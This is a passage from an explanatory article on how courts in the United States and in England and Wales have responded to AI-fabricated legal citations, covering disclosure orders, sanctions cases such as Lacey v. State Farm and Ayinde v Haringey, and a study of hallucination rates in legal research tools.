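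Judge Christopher Boyko of the Northern District of Ohio went furthest by banning the use of AI to prepare any filing. Violators risk fines, contempt or the dismissal of their lawsuit, and lawyers who discover AI use in any document in their case must report it immediately. *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* exempts information from legal search engines such as Westlaw and general ones such as Google. This exemption has become hard to apply because Google began adding generative AI to its search engine in 2023, and the specialist legal research tools in the tests Gunder reported also hallucinated.

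A reminder adds no new duty. Fuentes included one in his order, telling filers that he would still treat a signature under Rule 11 as a statement that they had read the cases they cited. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, settled for a reminder after first trying to do more.

### The Fifth Circuit's abandoned rule

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider a rule on AI. At least 14 federal trial courts already had one, according to LawNext's *In First for a U.S. Appeals Court, 5th U.S. Circuit Court Considers* (2023). The Fifth Circuit's *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5TH CIR. R. 32.3* gave the public until January 4, 2024 to comment.

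The Fifth Circuit already required filers to certify that their briefs met its rules on matters such as typeface and length. King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* quotes the sentence that the proposal would have added to that certificate. Filers would have certified either that they had not used generative AI to draft the document, or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy, including the citations and legal analysis.

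The list of commenters published by the Fifth Circuit (2024) has 17 names. One lawyer's email had the subject line "5th Cir bans GenAI", although the proposal allowed filers to use AI if a human checked the results. An article in The Texas Lawbook called the proposal largely redundant and warned that it might lead to "satellite litigation", or side disputes over the certificate that have little to do with the case. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won't Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024) reported that many lawyers told the court that existing rules already guarded against false information.

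The Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed rule in June 2024. Its one-paragraph *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminds lawyers and parties to check their filings carefully, "as the rules already require", and warns that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense."

Grimm called this a "wise choice", and he and Grossman hoped other courts would also not adopt AI rules, according to Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*. Courts have not settled on one approach since. In June 2026, a federal judge in Alexandria, Virginia, said the court there would not issue standing orders on AI, according to Baker Botts. Less than two weeks earlier, a judge in Orlando had issued one that was much stricter than Starr's.

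### The argument over standing orders

Grossman is a lawyer who teaches computer science, Grimm is a retired federal judge and Brown is a computer scientist. Their article contains the most complete early argument against the orders.

One complaint about these orders is that they are vague. If an order covers "artificial intelligence" without defining it, a lawyer has to guess whether to report a grammar checker or a legal database that accepts questions in ordinary English. The answer can also change whenever a software company adds a feature. And because each judge writes a separate order, lawyers must find out which one applies and risk a penalty if they get it wrong.

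Grossman and colleagues also worry that disclosure rules could expose lawyers' work product, the material they prepare for a lawsuit, which American law generally shields from the other side. A lawyer who has to explain how they used an AI tool may reveal something about their strategy. They may decide it is safer not to use the tool, even if it would have saved the client money. People who cannot afford a lawyer might lose the most, because a chatbot may be the only help they have.

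Grossman and colleagues argue mainly that the standing orders are redundant. Rule 11 and the rules of professional conduct already require lawyers to check their citations, and the penalties can include the loss of a license. They find it "hard to imagine" what a standing order would add if these rules and penalties do not deter someone.

A judge in Orlando issued the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in a single lawsuit. Every filing in that case must include one of two statements, copied word for word and signed under penalty of perjury. In one, the filer swears that they did not use AI. In the other, they explain how they used it and swear that they read every case they cite.

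Both statements are partly meant to educate. Each includes a declaration that the filer has reviewed Rule 11, and the judge wanted an "inescapable recognition" of the rule's demands. The declaration has some use because a filer without a lawyer may never have heard of Rule 11. The judge also pointed out that AI makes a filing easy to produce, while taxpayers pay for the court to discover that a case doesn't exist.

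The order also makes it easier to impose a sanction. The judge may strike any filing that lacks the required statement without deciding what the filer knew or intended, whereas in *Mata* Judge Castel had to find that the lawyers acted in bad faith. The redundancy argument is therefore too strong, even though the duty to check citations already existed.

The Orlando order addresses vagueness by exempting the traditional use of Westlaw, Lexis and search engines, and by instructing filers to disclose whenever they are in doubt. This spares filers some guesswork, but it will also produce disclosures about harmless software. As these accumulate, people will have less reason to pay attention to any disclosure.

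Grossman and colleagues do support public warnings. If a court wants a rule, they favor a single one for all its judges, adopted after public comment. They also see no problem with requiring self-represented litigants to disclose AI help, which they compare to existing requirements to disclose when a lawyer has secretly helped write a filing. Canada's Federal Court rejected this distinction between self-represented litigants and lawyers as unfair. The disagreement is about whether lawyers' existing duties are enough to make them check their citations. The lawyers in *Park v. Kim* and *Hussein* failed to do so despite those duties.

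### Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition

In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* (April 2026), Judge Nina Wang of the federal trial court in Colorado rejected a constitutional challenge to the court's standing order on AI. The plaintiff had asked her to withdraw a reference to the order. He argued that the order compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied him due process and equal protection, encroached on work product and amounted to legislating from the bench.

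Wang rejected the arguments against compelled AI disclosure in one sentence: "These arguments are without merit" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, 2026). The order at issue seems to be one that requires every filing to state whether anyone used generative AI to prepare it. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign the statement. If AI drafted any of the text, they must also certify that a human reviewed it for accuracy and that the citations are real.

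The blog post gives the reasoning missing from the ruling. Courts require filers to state many things, such as a brief's length or who paid for an outside group's brief, and the First Amendment generally allows this. A rule requiring lawyers to include the Pledge of Allegiance in their briefs might be different, because it would compel them to express a viewpoint.

This answers the free-speech claim well but does not address work product, which Wang addressed only in that one sentence. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, so another judge could still take the work-product objection seriously. The objection would be stronger against an order like Fuentes's, which required parties to disclose how they had used AI, than against one that mostly requires them to disclose whether they used it.

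### The filers whom disclosure misses

Even a lawful disclosure rule has a basic flaw, because a declaration identifies the tool someone used but does not show whether the citations are real.

A person who does not check citations is also unlikely to check whether the court has a rule about AI, so the filers for whom a disclosure rule matters most are the least likely to comply. If one lawyer verifies every case a chatbot finds and declares the use of AI, while another does neither, the court is warned only about the accurate brief. If the Federal Court's clerks had checked only the filings that came with a declaration, they would have looked at three or four in 2024 and skipped the brief in *Hussein*.

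Judges also have no reliable way to catch someone who falsely denies using AI. Grossman and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI-text detector wrongly flagged work by students who were not native English speakers. A missing or false declaration tends to come to light when a fake citation is found, and by then the court no longer needs the declaration as a warning.

Disclosing AI use can also put a filer at a disadvantage. The Federal Court promises not to hold a declaration against anyone, but the declaration is meant to make opponents read the filing more suspiciously, and a filer who stays silent avoids that. The Orlando certificates create a similar incentive not to disclose. People who admit to using AI must swear that they read every case, while those who deny it only acknowledge a duty to do so. The denial is therefore easier to sign, apart from the threat of prosecution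 for perjury.

Most Canadian courts and tribunals have not adopted disclosure rules. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, found that in July 2026, 19 required disclosure, six prohibited some uses of AI and 167 had no AI policy. Macintosh Zheng recommends requiring disclosure and promising that it will not count against the filer. The Federal Court's experience is discouraging, because a year after it made that promise, it had counted only four or five disclosures.

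Two of Macintosh Zheng's other suggestions would help whether or not anyone discloses AI use. One is to teach people how to check a case. Canada's Social Security Tribunal does this by telling people to search legal databases and explaining that a case they can't find may not exist. The other is to tell people what to do when they discover their own mistake. The Orlando order did something like this by giving everyone in the lawsuit ten days to withdraw earlier filings.

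A rule can also address fabricated citations without mentioning AI. Moore noted in *Hussein* that Ontario does not require lawyers to disclose AI use but does require them to certify that every authority in their written argument is authentic.

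## Lacey v. State Farm: false citations that almost shaped a ruling

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in Los Angeles, a lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to his co-counsel without telling them he had used AI. The outline contained false citations, and they used it to write a brief. Michael Wilner, a retired federal magistrate judge, found the brief persuasive until he looked up the cases and discovered the false citations.

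These lawyers were much better equipped than the ones in *Mata*. They worked at two established firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, and had Westlaw. Two of the three AI tools used for the outline were legal research products.

Jacquelyn Lacey sued her insurer, State Farm, alleging that it had handled a claim in bad faith. State Farm withheld some internal documents as privileged, mainly claiming that they contained confidential legal advice. In January 2025, largely to resolve this dispute, the trial court appointed Wilner as special master, an outsider who handles part of a case for the judge. After a hearing on April 7, both sides prepared short extra briefs on whether Wilner should read some of the documents himself before deciding.

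### How the outline became a brief

Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for another trial, so on April 9 he emailed his colleagues an outline instead of a draft. He later described his research in a sworn declaration, which the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) put on the public docket with Wilner's order. He had used CoCounsel, an AI assistant from Westlaw's parent company, Thomson Reuters, as well as Westlaw's own AI research tool and, briefly, Google's Gemini, a general chatbot. He did not tell the K&L Gates lawyers that he had used these tools, and they did not ask.

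An associate at K&L Gates wrote the brief. He checked the cases he added from Westlaw but not the ones already in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards, so he believed someone there had checked the outline's cases. A K&L Gates partner commented on the draft's overall argument and assumed someone would check the citations before filing, while Copeland assumed someone already had.

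K&L Gates had an AI policy that blocked its lawyers from using tools such as CoCounsel until they had training, and neither of the two lawyers on the brief had access. The policy made no difference, because the false citations arrived by email from another firm.

About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations from real cases were fake. Some of the other errors were only wrong page numbers. Wilner concluded that the lawyers' reliance on AI had caused the problem. Copeland was less certain, and wrote that he might have copied his research incorrectly. A copying mistake could explain a wrong page number, but it is unlikely to explain a nonexistent case with a quotation that fit the argument. Nobody established which of the three tools produced which error, so *Lacey* alone is weak evidence against the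 specialist products.

### Three versions in one day

Wilner received the brief at about noon on April 14 and looked up some of the cited cases on Westlaw. The lawyers had quoted a long passage that strongly supported their position from *National Steel Products Co. v. Superior Court*, a real case that does not contain the passage. They had also cited *Booth v. Allstate Ins. Co.* for the statement that an insurer cannot use privilege "to shield evidence of bad faith". Wilner searched for *Booth* by its citation and by the parties' names, and found nothing.

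At about 4 p.m. he emailed the lawyers and asked them to check both citations. Around the same time, they filed a second version of the brief, which an assistant described as a "cosmetic" correction to some screenshots. It still cited *Booth*, and the *National Steel* quotation now had a string of random letters in the middle. Copeland later blamed a typing error and an upload glitch.

A third version arrived at about 6 p.m., without the material Wilner had asked about. The associate's covering email said that the two references "were inadvertently included prior to filing". He did not mention AI, and apparently still did not know it had been used.

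The lawyers' replacement citations were also careless. In place of *Booth*, they cited an Arizona Supreme Court decision to support a sentence about California courts' views, although Wilner allowed that the decision might have relied partly on California law. They replaced the fake *National Steel* quotation with a genuine one but cited the wrong page. About half a dozen AI errors remained elsewhere in the brief. The K&L Gates partner said he had been confident that the problems were mostly limited to those Wilner had found.

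The next day Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain under oath who was responsible and whether anyone had used AI. He also required one of the two senior lawyers to check every citation and quotation personally. These orders revealed the use of AI and the remaining errors, including a second nonexistent case, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*. Until then, the lawyers had corrected only the two citations Wilner had asked about.

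### The penalty, and who paid it

Wilner issued his decision on May 5. Like Castel in *Mata*, he considered whether the lawyers had acted in bad faith. In California's federal courts, recklessness can amount to bad faith when combined with something more, such as an improper purpose. Wilner found that the lawyers had been reckless and that their improper purpose was to influence his view of the privilege dispute. The finding of improper purpose seems weak, since every brief is meant to influence its reader and Wilner accepted that the K&L Gates lawyers had not known about the AI. His criticism of their conduct after his email is more convincing, because they knew by then that something was wrong with the research and sent him another bad brief.

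Wilner ordered the two firms to pay State Farm $31,100, more than six times the fine in *Mata*. Of this, $26,100 reimbursed State Farm for the fees it had advanced for Wilner's work on the false citations. The other $5,000 went toward the almost $25,000 in legal fees that State Farm incurred for its brief and the sanctions hearing. Wilner did not think making the firms pay those legal fees in full was necessary to deter others.

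He also threw out Lacey's extra briefs and denied her all the documents and other relief she had sought. He reasoned that lawyers would stop citing fake law if doing so lost their clients' motions. Lacey did not have to pay anything, but she lost the motion through no fault of her own.

Wilner did not penalize the individual lawyers. He called the episode a "collective debacle" and found that their admissions and apologies were sincere. Copeland told him that exposure alone would keep the team from doing it again. Wilner agreed, but Rule 11 also required him to consider deterring other lawyers, so he penalized the firms. He declined to name everyone involved in the body of his order, though their declarations are attached to it.

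He ended by writing, "I read their brief, was persuaded (or at least intrigued)", and said he had looked up the decisions to learn more. He said the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order. It's unclear how close it came, because he emailed the lawyers within about four hours of receiving the brief and did not say that he had started to write a ruling.

### Do specialist research tools solve the problem?

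One obvious lesson of *Mata* was to use an AI tool with access to real cases. Most such tools use a method called retrieval-augmented generation. They search a legal database and give the documents they find to a language model, which uses them to answer the question. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said this method cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

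*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims and produced the 17 to 33 percent range that Gunder reported. The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Seventy were about differences between courts or recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers put each question to two Thomson Reuters tools, one LexisNexis tool and, for comparison, GPT-4 without any database, then graded the answers by hand. A second grader independently graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85 percent of the time.

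An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to respond, missed the point or gave no source for its key claims.

Results for the specialist tools, from Magesh and colleagues:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | More than 1 in 6 |
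| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | About 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but the two Thomson Reuters tools also left more questions unanswered, and the answers they gave were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's.

The vendors could defend their advertising by defining hallucination more narrowly. LexisNexis kept its promise in the sense that its links led to real documents, and one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes or regulations. Magesh and colleagues reply that, by that definition, a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question and still be "hallucination-free". Their broader definition is better for judging whether a lawyer can rely on an answer, but it also counts misrepresented authorities, so many of the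 errors behind the 17 to 33 percent range were not fabricated citations.

A tool that retrieves real documents can still give wrong answers, because it searches for text that resembles the question, and that text may not be good law. In one test, Lexis+ AI relied on a California decision, *Arturo D.*, to explain when police may search a car for a driver's identification, and cited a later case, *People v. Lopez*, in support. Both cases are real and on the right subject, but *Lopez* had overruled *Arturo D.* Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of the U.S. Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. When asked about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI produced a real opinion written by another judge.

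Magesh and colleagues ran their questions between March and May 2024. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have had more than two years to improve their products since then, so these percentages may not hold for the versions on sale in late 2026. But a more recent case shows that this kind of error has not disappeared.

### Farris: real cases, false quotations

*United States v. Farris* (2026), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, concerns a brief first drafted by CoCounsel. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a Kentucky drug-trafficking case and was appealing a sentencing increase for having led others. The court had appointed Steven Howe to represent him at public expense. Howe's law office acquired CoCounsel in August 2025. A member of his staff uploaded documents from the trial court, and the program produced a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours in the same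 file. He prepared his reply brief the same way.

The judges first became suspicious because the file Howe submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources he cited or in any other authority they could find. Howe had also misdescribed two of the same court's earlier decisions. He wrote that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld that increase. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did set an increase aside, but because of how the trial judge had counted the participants in the crime. The defendant in that case had admitted to directing others. All of these sources are real, so only someone who read them could have caught the errors.

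The Sixth Circuit cited Magesh and colleagues as a reason for caution even with tools from trusted companies. It suggested that lawyers who use AI should check its output, consider telling their clients or asking for their consent, protect confidential information, adopt a firm-wide policy, bill fairly for the time and keep up with local rules. Only checking the output would have caught Howe's errors. The judges also stressed that lawyers must verify every citation and the point it supports, whatever tool they use, and that Howe should not have left his staff to supervise the AI's work.

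Howe answered the court promptly and admitted everything. He had never been disciplined in 40 years of practice. The court still removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible disciplinary proceedings. A new lawyer had to write new briefs, which delayed Farris's appeal.

*Farris* shows that lawyers still need to check the output of a specialist tool. The case does not show how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes, because a lawyer who gets an accurate draft from it, or corrects a bad one, never appears in an opinion like this.

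### When the opponent does not notice

Avianca's lawyers exposed the fake cases in *Mata*, but State Farm's lawyers had no opportunity to do so in *Lacey* before Wilner did, because both sides filed their briefs at the same time. The opponents in the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025) had plenty of opportunity but missed the fabrications.

Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued over unpaid wages and commissions, lost, and appealed. Her opening brief contained 23 quotations from cases, 21 of them fabricated. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, had used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then run it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Mixon in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*. The false quotations still remained in the brief, much as Schwartz's question to ChatGPT had failed to expose *Varghese* as fake.

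The opposing lawyers answered Noland's arguments on their merits and seem to have learned of the fabrications only when the court ordered Mostafavi to explain them. They may not have needed to read the cases she cited. Several of the fake quotations concerned whether a judge could consider a second request to decide the case without a trial. The California Supreme Court had already settled that point against her in *Le Francois v. Goel*, so the opposing lawyers could win that argument by citing one decision.

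The court fined Mostafavi $10,000, payable to the court. It did not sanction him with a payment to the other side because the opposing lawyers had neither alerted it to the false quotations nor filed a sworn statement of their fees. The other side still received its ordinary appellate costs.

Bloomberg Law's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025) interprets the ruling as a reason for lawyers to check an opponent's citations, calling this "a form of financial self-defense". The incentive is real but probably small, because checking every quotation costs the client money in every case, and there is something to recover only if the quotations turn out to be false. *Noland* also does not guarantee payment to a lawyer who finds false quotations.

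Some opponents do check citations. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a California appeals court ordered another lawyer to pay $7,500 after the opposing firm complained of made-up quotations and misstated cases in his brief. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found eight faulty uses of authority in a motion and started to draft an order to show cause, but held it back to see what the opposing lawyers would do.

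In a Mississippi case, both sides cited fake cases, so waiting for one side to flag the other's would not have helped Judge Sharion Aycock. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city of Aberdeen over legal fees. While reviewing the briefs in late 2025, Aycock could not find four cases that the city's lawyers had cited or two that Withers's lawyers had. Her *Order to Show Cause* (2025), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, required all four lawyers to appear and bring two copies of each missing case.

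Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who did the drafting and a Mississippi lawyer who also signed. Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, had used a drafting program called First Drafts. Kathryn Williams, for the city, had used research software that, as she first told the judge, covered the states where her firm usually practiced, which did not include Mississippi. Her firm's policy required lawyers to verify the software's output, but she had not done so. Neither local lawyer knew about the AI or checked the citations. One had discussed the drafts with Wilson, and the other had let Williams add his signature to filings he had not read.

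All four lawyers learned from the judge that their own filings cited fake cases, so neither side had warned the other. This is unsurprising, since lawyers who do not look up their own cases are unlikely to look up their opponents'.

In her *Sanctions Order* of June 8, 2026, Aycock fined Williams $3,500, Wilson $2,500 and the local lawyers $1,000 each. She removed all four from the case and barred Williams and Wilson from appearing in her court for two years. She had already canceled the trial, which was due to start in March. The city had to find new lawyers, and Withers had to do the same or represent himself.

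Wilson apologized to Aycock at a hearing in January, but in March she again cited nonexistent cases and statutes in two documents she filed in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. Aycock could not count these filings toward the penalty, but concluded that the apology had not been sincere.

### Errors that nobody catches

The judges in these cases found the errors partly by luck. Wilner looked up the citations that interested him, and a careless file name helped expose Howe. Aycock found the fake cases because she had to rule on the motions, and she might never have looked if the parties had settled first.

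A judge who checks citations can still miss errors. Wilner's first email covered two of about nine faulty citations. Aycock found two nonexistent cases in Withers's brief, but when his local lawyer reviewed everything they had filed, she found misstatements of law and a fake quotation in other documents, as well as another use of one of the fake cases. A sanctions order can therefore undercount the errors even in the lawsuit it describes.

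Some errors are probably more likely to escape notice than others. False quotations from real cases are harder to spot than nonexistent cases. A false citation for a familiar and correct point of law may be the hardest to catch, because a judge who already agrees with the point has little reason to look it up. Wilner remarked that the false citations in *Lacey* were not far wrong about the law, and Williams said the same about those in her case. Neither judge accepted this as an excuse, but it suggests that some undetected false citations leave the outcome unchanged. Others may affect it, and a few judges have issued orders that contain false citations themselves.

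None of this shows what share of all filings contain errors. To estimate that, a court would have to read every source cited in a random sample of filings, including ones that nobody suspects.

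## Ayinde v Haringey: the response in England and Wales

In England and Wales, a judge who suspects that a lawyer has cited fake cases can refer the matter to a special High Court hearing about the lawyer's conduct. In June 2025, the High Court dealt with two such referrals together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. The judges also warned the leaders of the legal profession that publishing guidance about AI had not been enough.

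### Five fake cases about housing

Frederick Ayinde wanted the London Borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed a decision that he had no priority need for housing. When it did not, he took the council to the High Court with the help of Haringey Law Centre, a charity. English solicitors usually run a case and hire a barrister to draft the legal arguments. The law centre hired Sarah Forey, who was in pupillage, the supervised final stage of a barrister's training.

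Forey cited five cases that do not exist. One of them, *El Gendi*, had the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates. Forey also wrote that the Housing Act "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, when under the Act a council only "may" do so.

The council's solicitor looked for the cases and told the law centre on February 4, 2025 that he could not find them. Two weeks later, after more searches and with a barrister's help, he wrote again to say that they did not exist. Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal at the law centre, repeatedly asked Forey for copies. Forey eventually sent her a draft reply to the council instead, which dismissed the false citations as "cosmetic errors" without explaining them. Hussain's supervisor, the solicitor Victor Amadigwe, told her she could send it if she changed "I" and "me" to "we", which she did.

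The council then asked for a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay costs caused by their own misconduct. By the hearing on April 3, it had given Ayinde somewhere to live, so only the lawyers' conduct remained in dispute. Forey told Mr Justice Ritchie that she kept copies of cases in a box, along with a list of what each one decided, and had "dragged and dropped" *El Gendi* from the list. Ritchie rejected this explanation because *El Gendi* does not exist, so she could not have copied it. He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and required a report to their professional regulators.

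A week later, a barrister standing in for Forey in another of the law centre's cases told a County Court judge that Forey's documents there also cited nonexistent cases.

### Eighteen fake cases in a banking dispute

The second referral came from an £89.4 million claim by Hamad Al-Haroun against Qatar National Bank and a related company. Al-Haroun asked the court to cancel an order giving the defendants more time to file evidence. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, supported the request with witness statements full of legal citations.

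Mrs Justice Dias noticed the problem when she decided the request without a hearing. Her court's judicial assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. One of the fake decisions named Dias as the judge. Many of the real cases did not contain the quotations attributed to them or did not support the argument.

Al-Haroun said he had found the citations with public AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources. Hussain said he had relied on his client's research without checking it. Hussain's barrister accepted that a lay client's research was "the very last thing" a solicitor should rely on. Another barrister had seen the documents earlier and advised against making the request but, according to Hussain's side, had not mentioned that any citations were fake.

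### What the judges could establish about AI

Al-Haroun admitted that AI had played a part in his case, although he did not say which tool produced which citation. Forey denied using AI for her research. Ritchie could not determine whether she had, but found that she had included the cases without caring whether they were real.

The High Court judges who later heard the referral saw some signs of AI in her text. The prose was formulaic, and it had the American spelling "emphasized", which she did not use in her letters. They thought she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and then lied about it in a signed statement, both of which would be contempt of court.

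In a statement filed the night before the hearing, Forey said she might have read AI summaries at the top of ordinary web searches without realizing what they were. If so, her denial could have been wrong but honest. The judges received no evidence that the fake cases had come from such a summary, and her lawyers did not directly argue that they had. Her list of cases might have helped, but she had deleted it in April. She said a senior member of her chambers, the group of barristers she worked with, had advised her to do so.

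In a 2026 case, the insolvency judge Mark Mullen read a junior solicitor's chat history and established that a chatbot had supplied a quotation from a nonexistent statute, according to *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting in the Ukrainian newspaper Закон і Бізнес.

For most purposes, the source of a false citation makes no difference. The High Court held that lawyers must check AI research just as they must check a trainee's work or something they found on the internet. The source mattered in Forey's case because it affected whether she had told the truth.

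### The Hamid procedure

The special hearing takes its name from *Hamid*, a 2012 immigration case. The High Court holds it under its inherent power to regulate its own procedures and enforce the duties that lawyers owe to the court.

A judge who suspects a breach sends the papers to the High Court judge responsible for Hamid referrals. In May 2025 this was Mr Justice Linden. He passed both cases to Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division, according to her order in *Alharoun v Qatar National Bank* (2025). She heard them with Mr Justice Johnson as a Divisional Court, a sitting of the High Court with more than one judge. The lawyers had to explain themselves in written statements and at a public hearing. The court gave judgment on June 6, four weeks after Ritchie and Dias made their referrals.

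The procedure gave the judges a fuller account of the facts than Ritchie had been able to get. Ayinde waived the confidentiality of his communications with his lawyers, so the court could read the law centre's emails and notes of phone calls. These records cleared the paralegal whose name was on the "cosmetic errors" email, because they showed that Forey had written it and Amadigwe had approved it. The judges also invited Forey's chambers to the hearing because she said that nobody there had supervised her properly. Her chambers disputed this in an email after the hearing, and the judges left the question to the regulator.

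### From public criticism to the police

The judges set out the responses available when a lawyer puts false material before a court:

| Response | When a court can use it | Use against these lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | For a breach of duty, but enough by itself only in exceptional cases | Forey, Amadigwe and Abid Hussain |
| Wasted costs order | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused a party needless expense | £2,000 each from Forey and the law centre |
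| Striking out a case | The false citations amount to an abuse of the court's process | None |
| Referral to a regulator | The lawyer probably broke a professional rule | Forey, Amadigwe and Abid Hussain |
| Contempt proceedings | The lawyer may have known the material was false, or had no honest belief that it was true | Possible against Forey, but not started |
| Referral to the police | There are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime | None |

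The court's response depends on factors such as how the false material came before it, how much time and money other people spent because of it, and whether the lawyer gave a prompt and truthful explanation.

A wasted costs order is easier to justify than the sanction in *Mata*, where Judge Castel had to find bad faith. In England, negligence is enough, though the lawyer's conduct must have cost somebody money. In May 2025, another English judge struck out the grounds of appeal in *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, where a former solicitor appealing against the loss of his license had cited 25 nonexistent cases.

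Contempt can lead to two years in prison. The most serious cases may also amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. Years before generative AI, a barrister went to prison for 12 months for deliberately getting someone else to put a fake case before a court.

### Why there were no contempt proceedings

The evidence against Abid Hussain did not reach the threshold for contempt. The judges accepted that he had not known the cases were fake, and pointed out that Dias would have recognised a fake decision attributed to her.

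Forey's case met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but the judges decided not to start them. Some factual questions were too difficult for the short form of trial used in contempt cases, and a trial of Forey alone could not examine the conduct of the people who had trained her and given her work. She had already faced public criticism and a regulator's investigation. She was also extremely junior, seemed to be working beyond her competence, and had difficulties at home. The judges added that their main concern was to make the consequences clear to other lawyers, and that their leniency toward her was "not a precedent".

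These are reasonable grounds for sparing a trainee. They also show that the most severe penalties are hard to impose when a lawyer denies using AI and the research records are gone, because contempt requires proof to the criminal standard.

### A demand for more than guidance

English lawyers had received several warnings before *Ayinde*. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, described *Mata* in a blog post in October 2023. The Solicitors Regulation Authority warned about hallucinations that November, and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, published guidance in January 2024. The judges concluded that guidance "on its own is insufficient".

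The court addressed the profession's leaders and regulators as well as the lawyers who had made the mistakes. Heads of chambers, managing partners of law firms and regulators had to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that every lawyer understood and followed the rules. The court would ask about those measures at future Hamid hearings. It also sent the judgment to the bodies representing barristers (the Bar Council), solicitors (the Law Society) and the Inns of Court, where barristers train.

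The judges did not specify what the measures should be. Amadigwe had already introduced one by telling his colleagues to check every case a barrister cites. That check would have caught Forey's mistake, and a similar rule at K&L Gates would have caught the false citations that arrived from another firm in *Lacey*. But checking takes time, and the law centre had very little money and many cases.

An English tax tribunal had suggested that AI users tell the tool not to answer if it is unsure. The High Court judges did not think this would materially reduce the risk of fabricated citations, and wrote that the "critical safeguard" was to check the output against an authoritative source. The National Archives provides such a source for free.

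### More cases, and referrals to regulators

False citations continued to appear. In February 2025 the barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three incidents in the United Kingdom. His list had 76 entries by early September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 by the end of October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The list includes suspected and disputed cases, and the increase partly reflects when Lee found and added them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's narrower search of published judgments found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *England and Wales Courts*).

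Some of the lawyers involved work for large institutions. In May 2026 Pinsent Masons, an international law firm, referred itself and three of its solicitors to the Solicitors Regulation Authority over hallucinations in a court case (LawFuel, *BigLaw AI Blunder*, 2026). In July it emerged that the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, had cited two fake cases to the High Court (LawFuel, *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions*, 2026). By November it had done so again. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges called this "unsatisfactory" but decided it had not affected the outcome.

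A referral only starts a regulator's investigation, so the *Ayinde* judgment does not show whether Forey, Amadigwe or Abid Hussain faced a professional penalty. Some lawyers have reported themselves, including a barrister who went to the Bar Standards Board in March 2026 after citing hallucinated cases to the High Court (Inner Temple Library's *Barrister self-reports to BSB after citing fake cases in skeleton* (2026)).

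The most severe professional penalty went to a foreign lawyer registered to practice in England. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck him off in September 2026 (Rose, 2026, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*). The tribunal criticized his repeated failure to verify AI-assisted submissions (Dino, 2026, *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*). But he had used the false citations to defend himself in disciplinary proceedings already under way, so his case is weak evidence of how a regulator would treat a lawyer whose only offense was a false citation.

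### The Civil Justice Council's proposals

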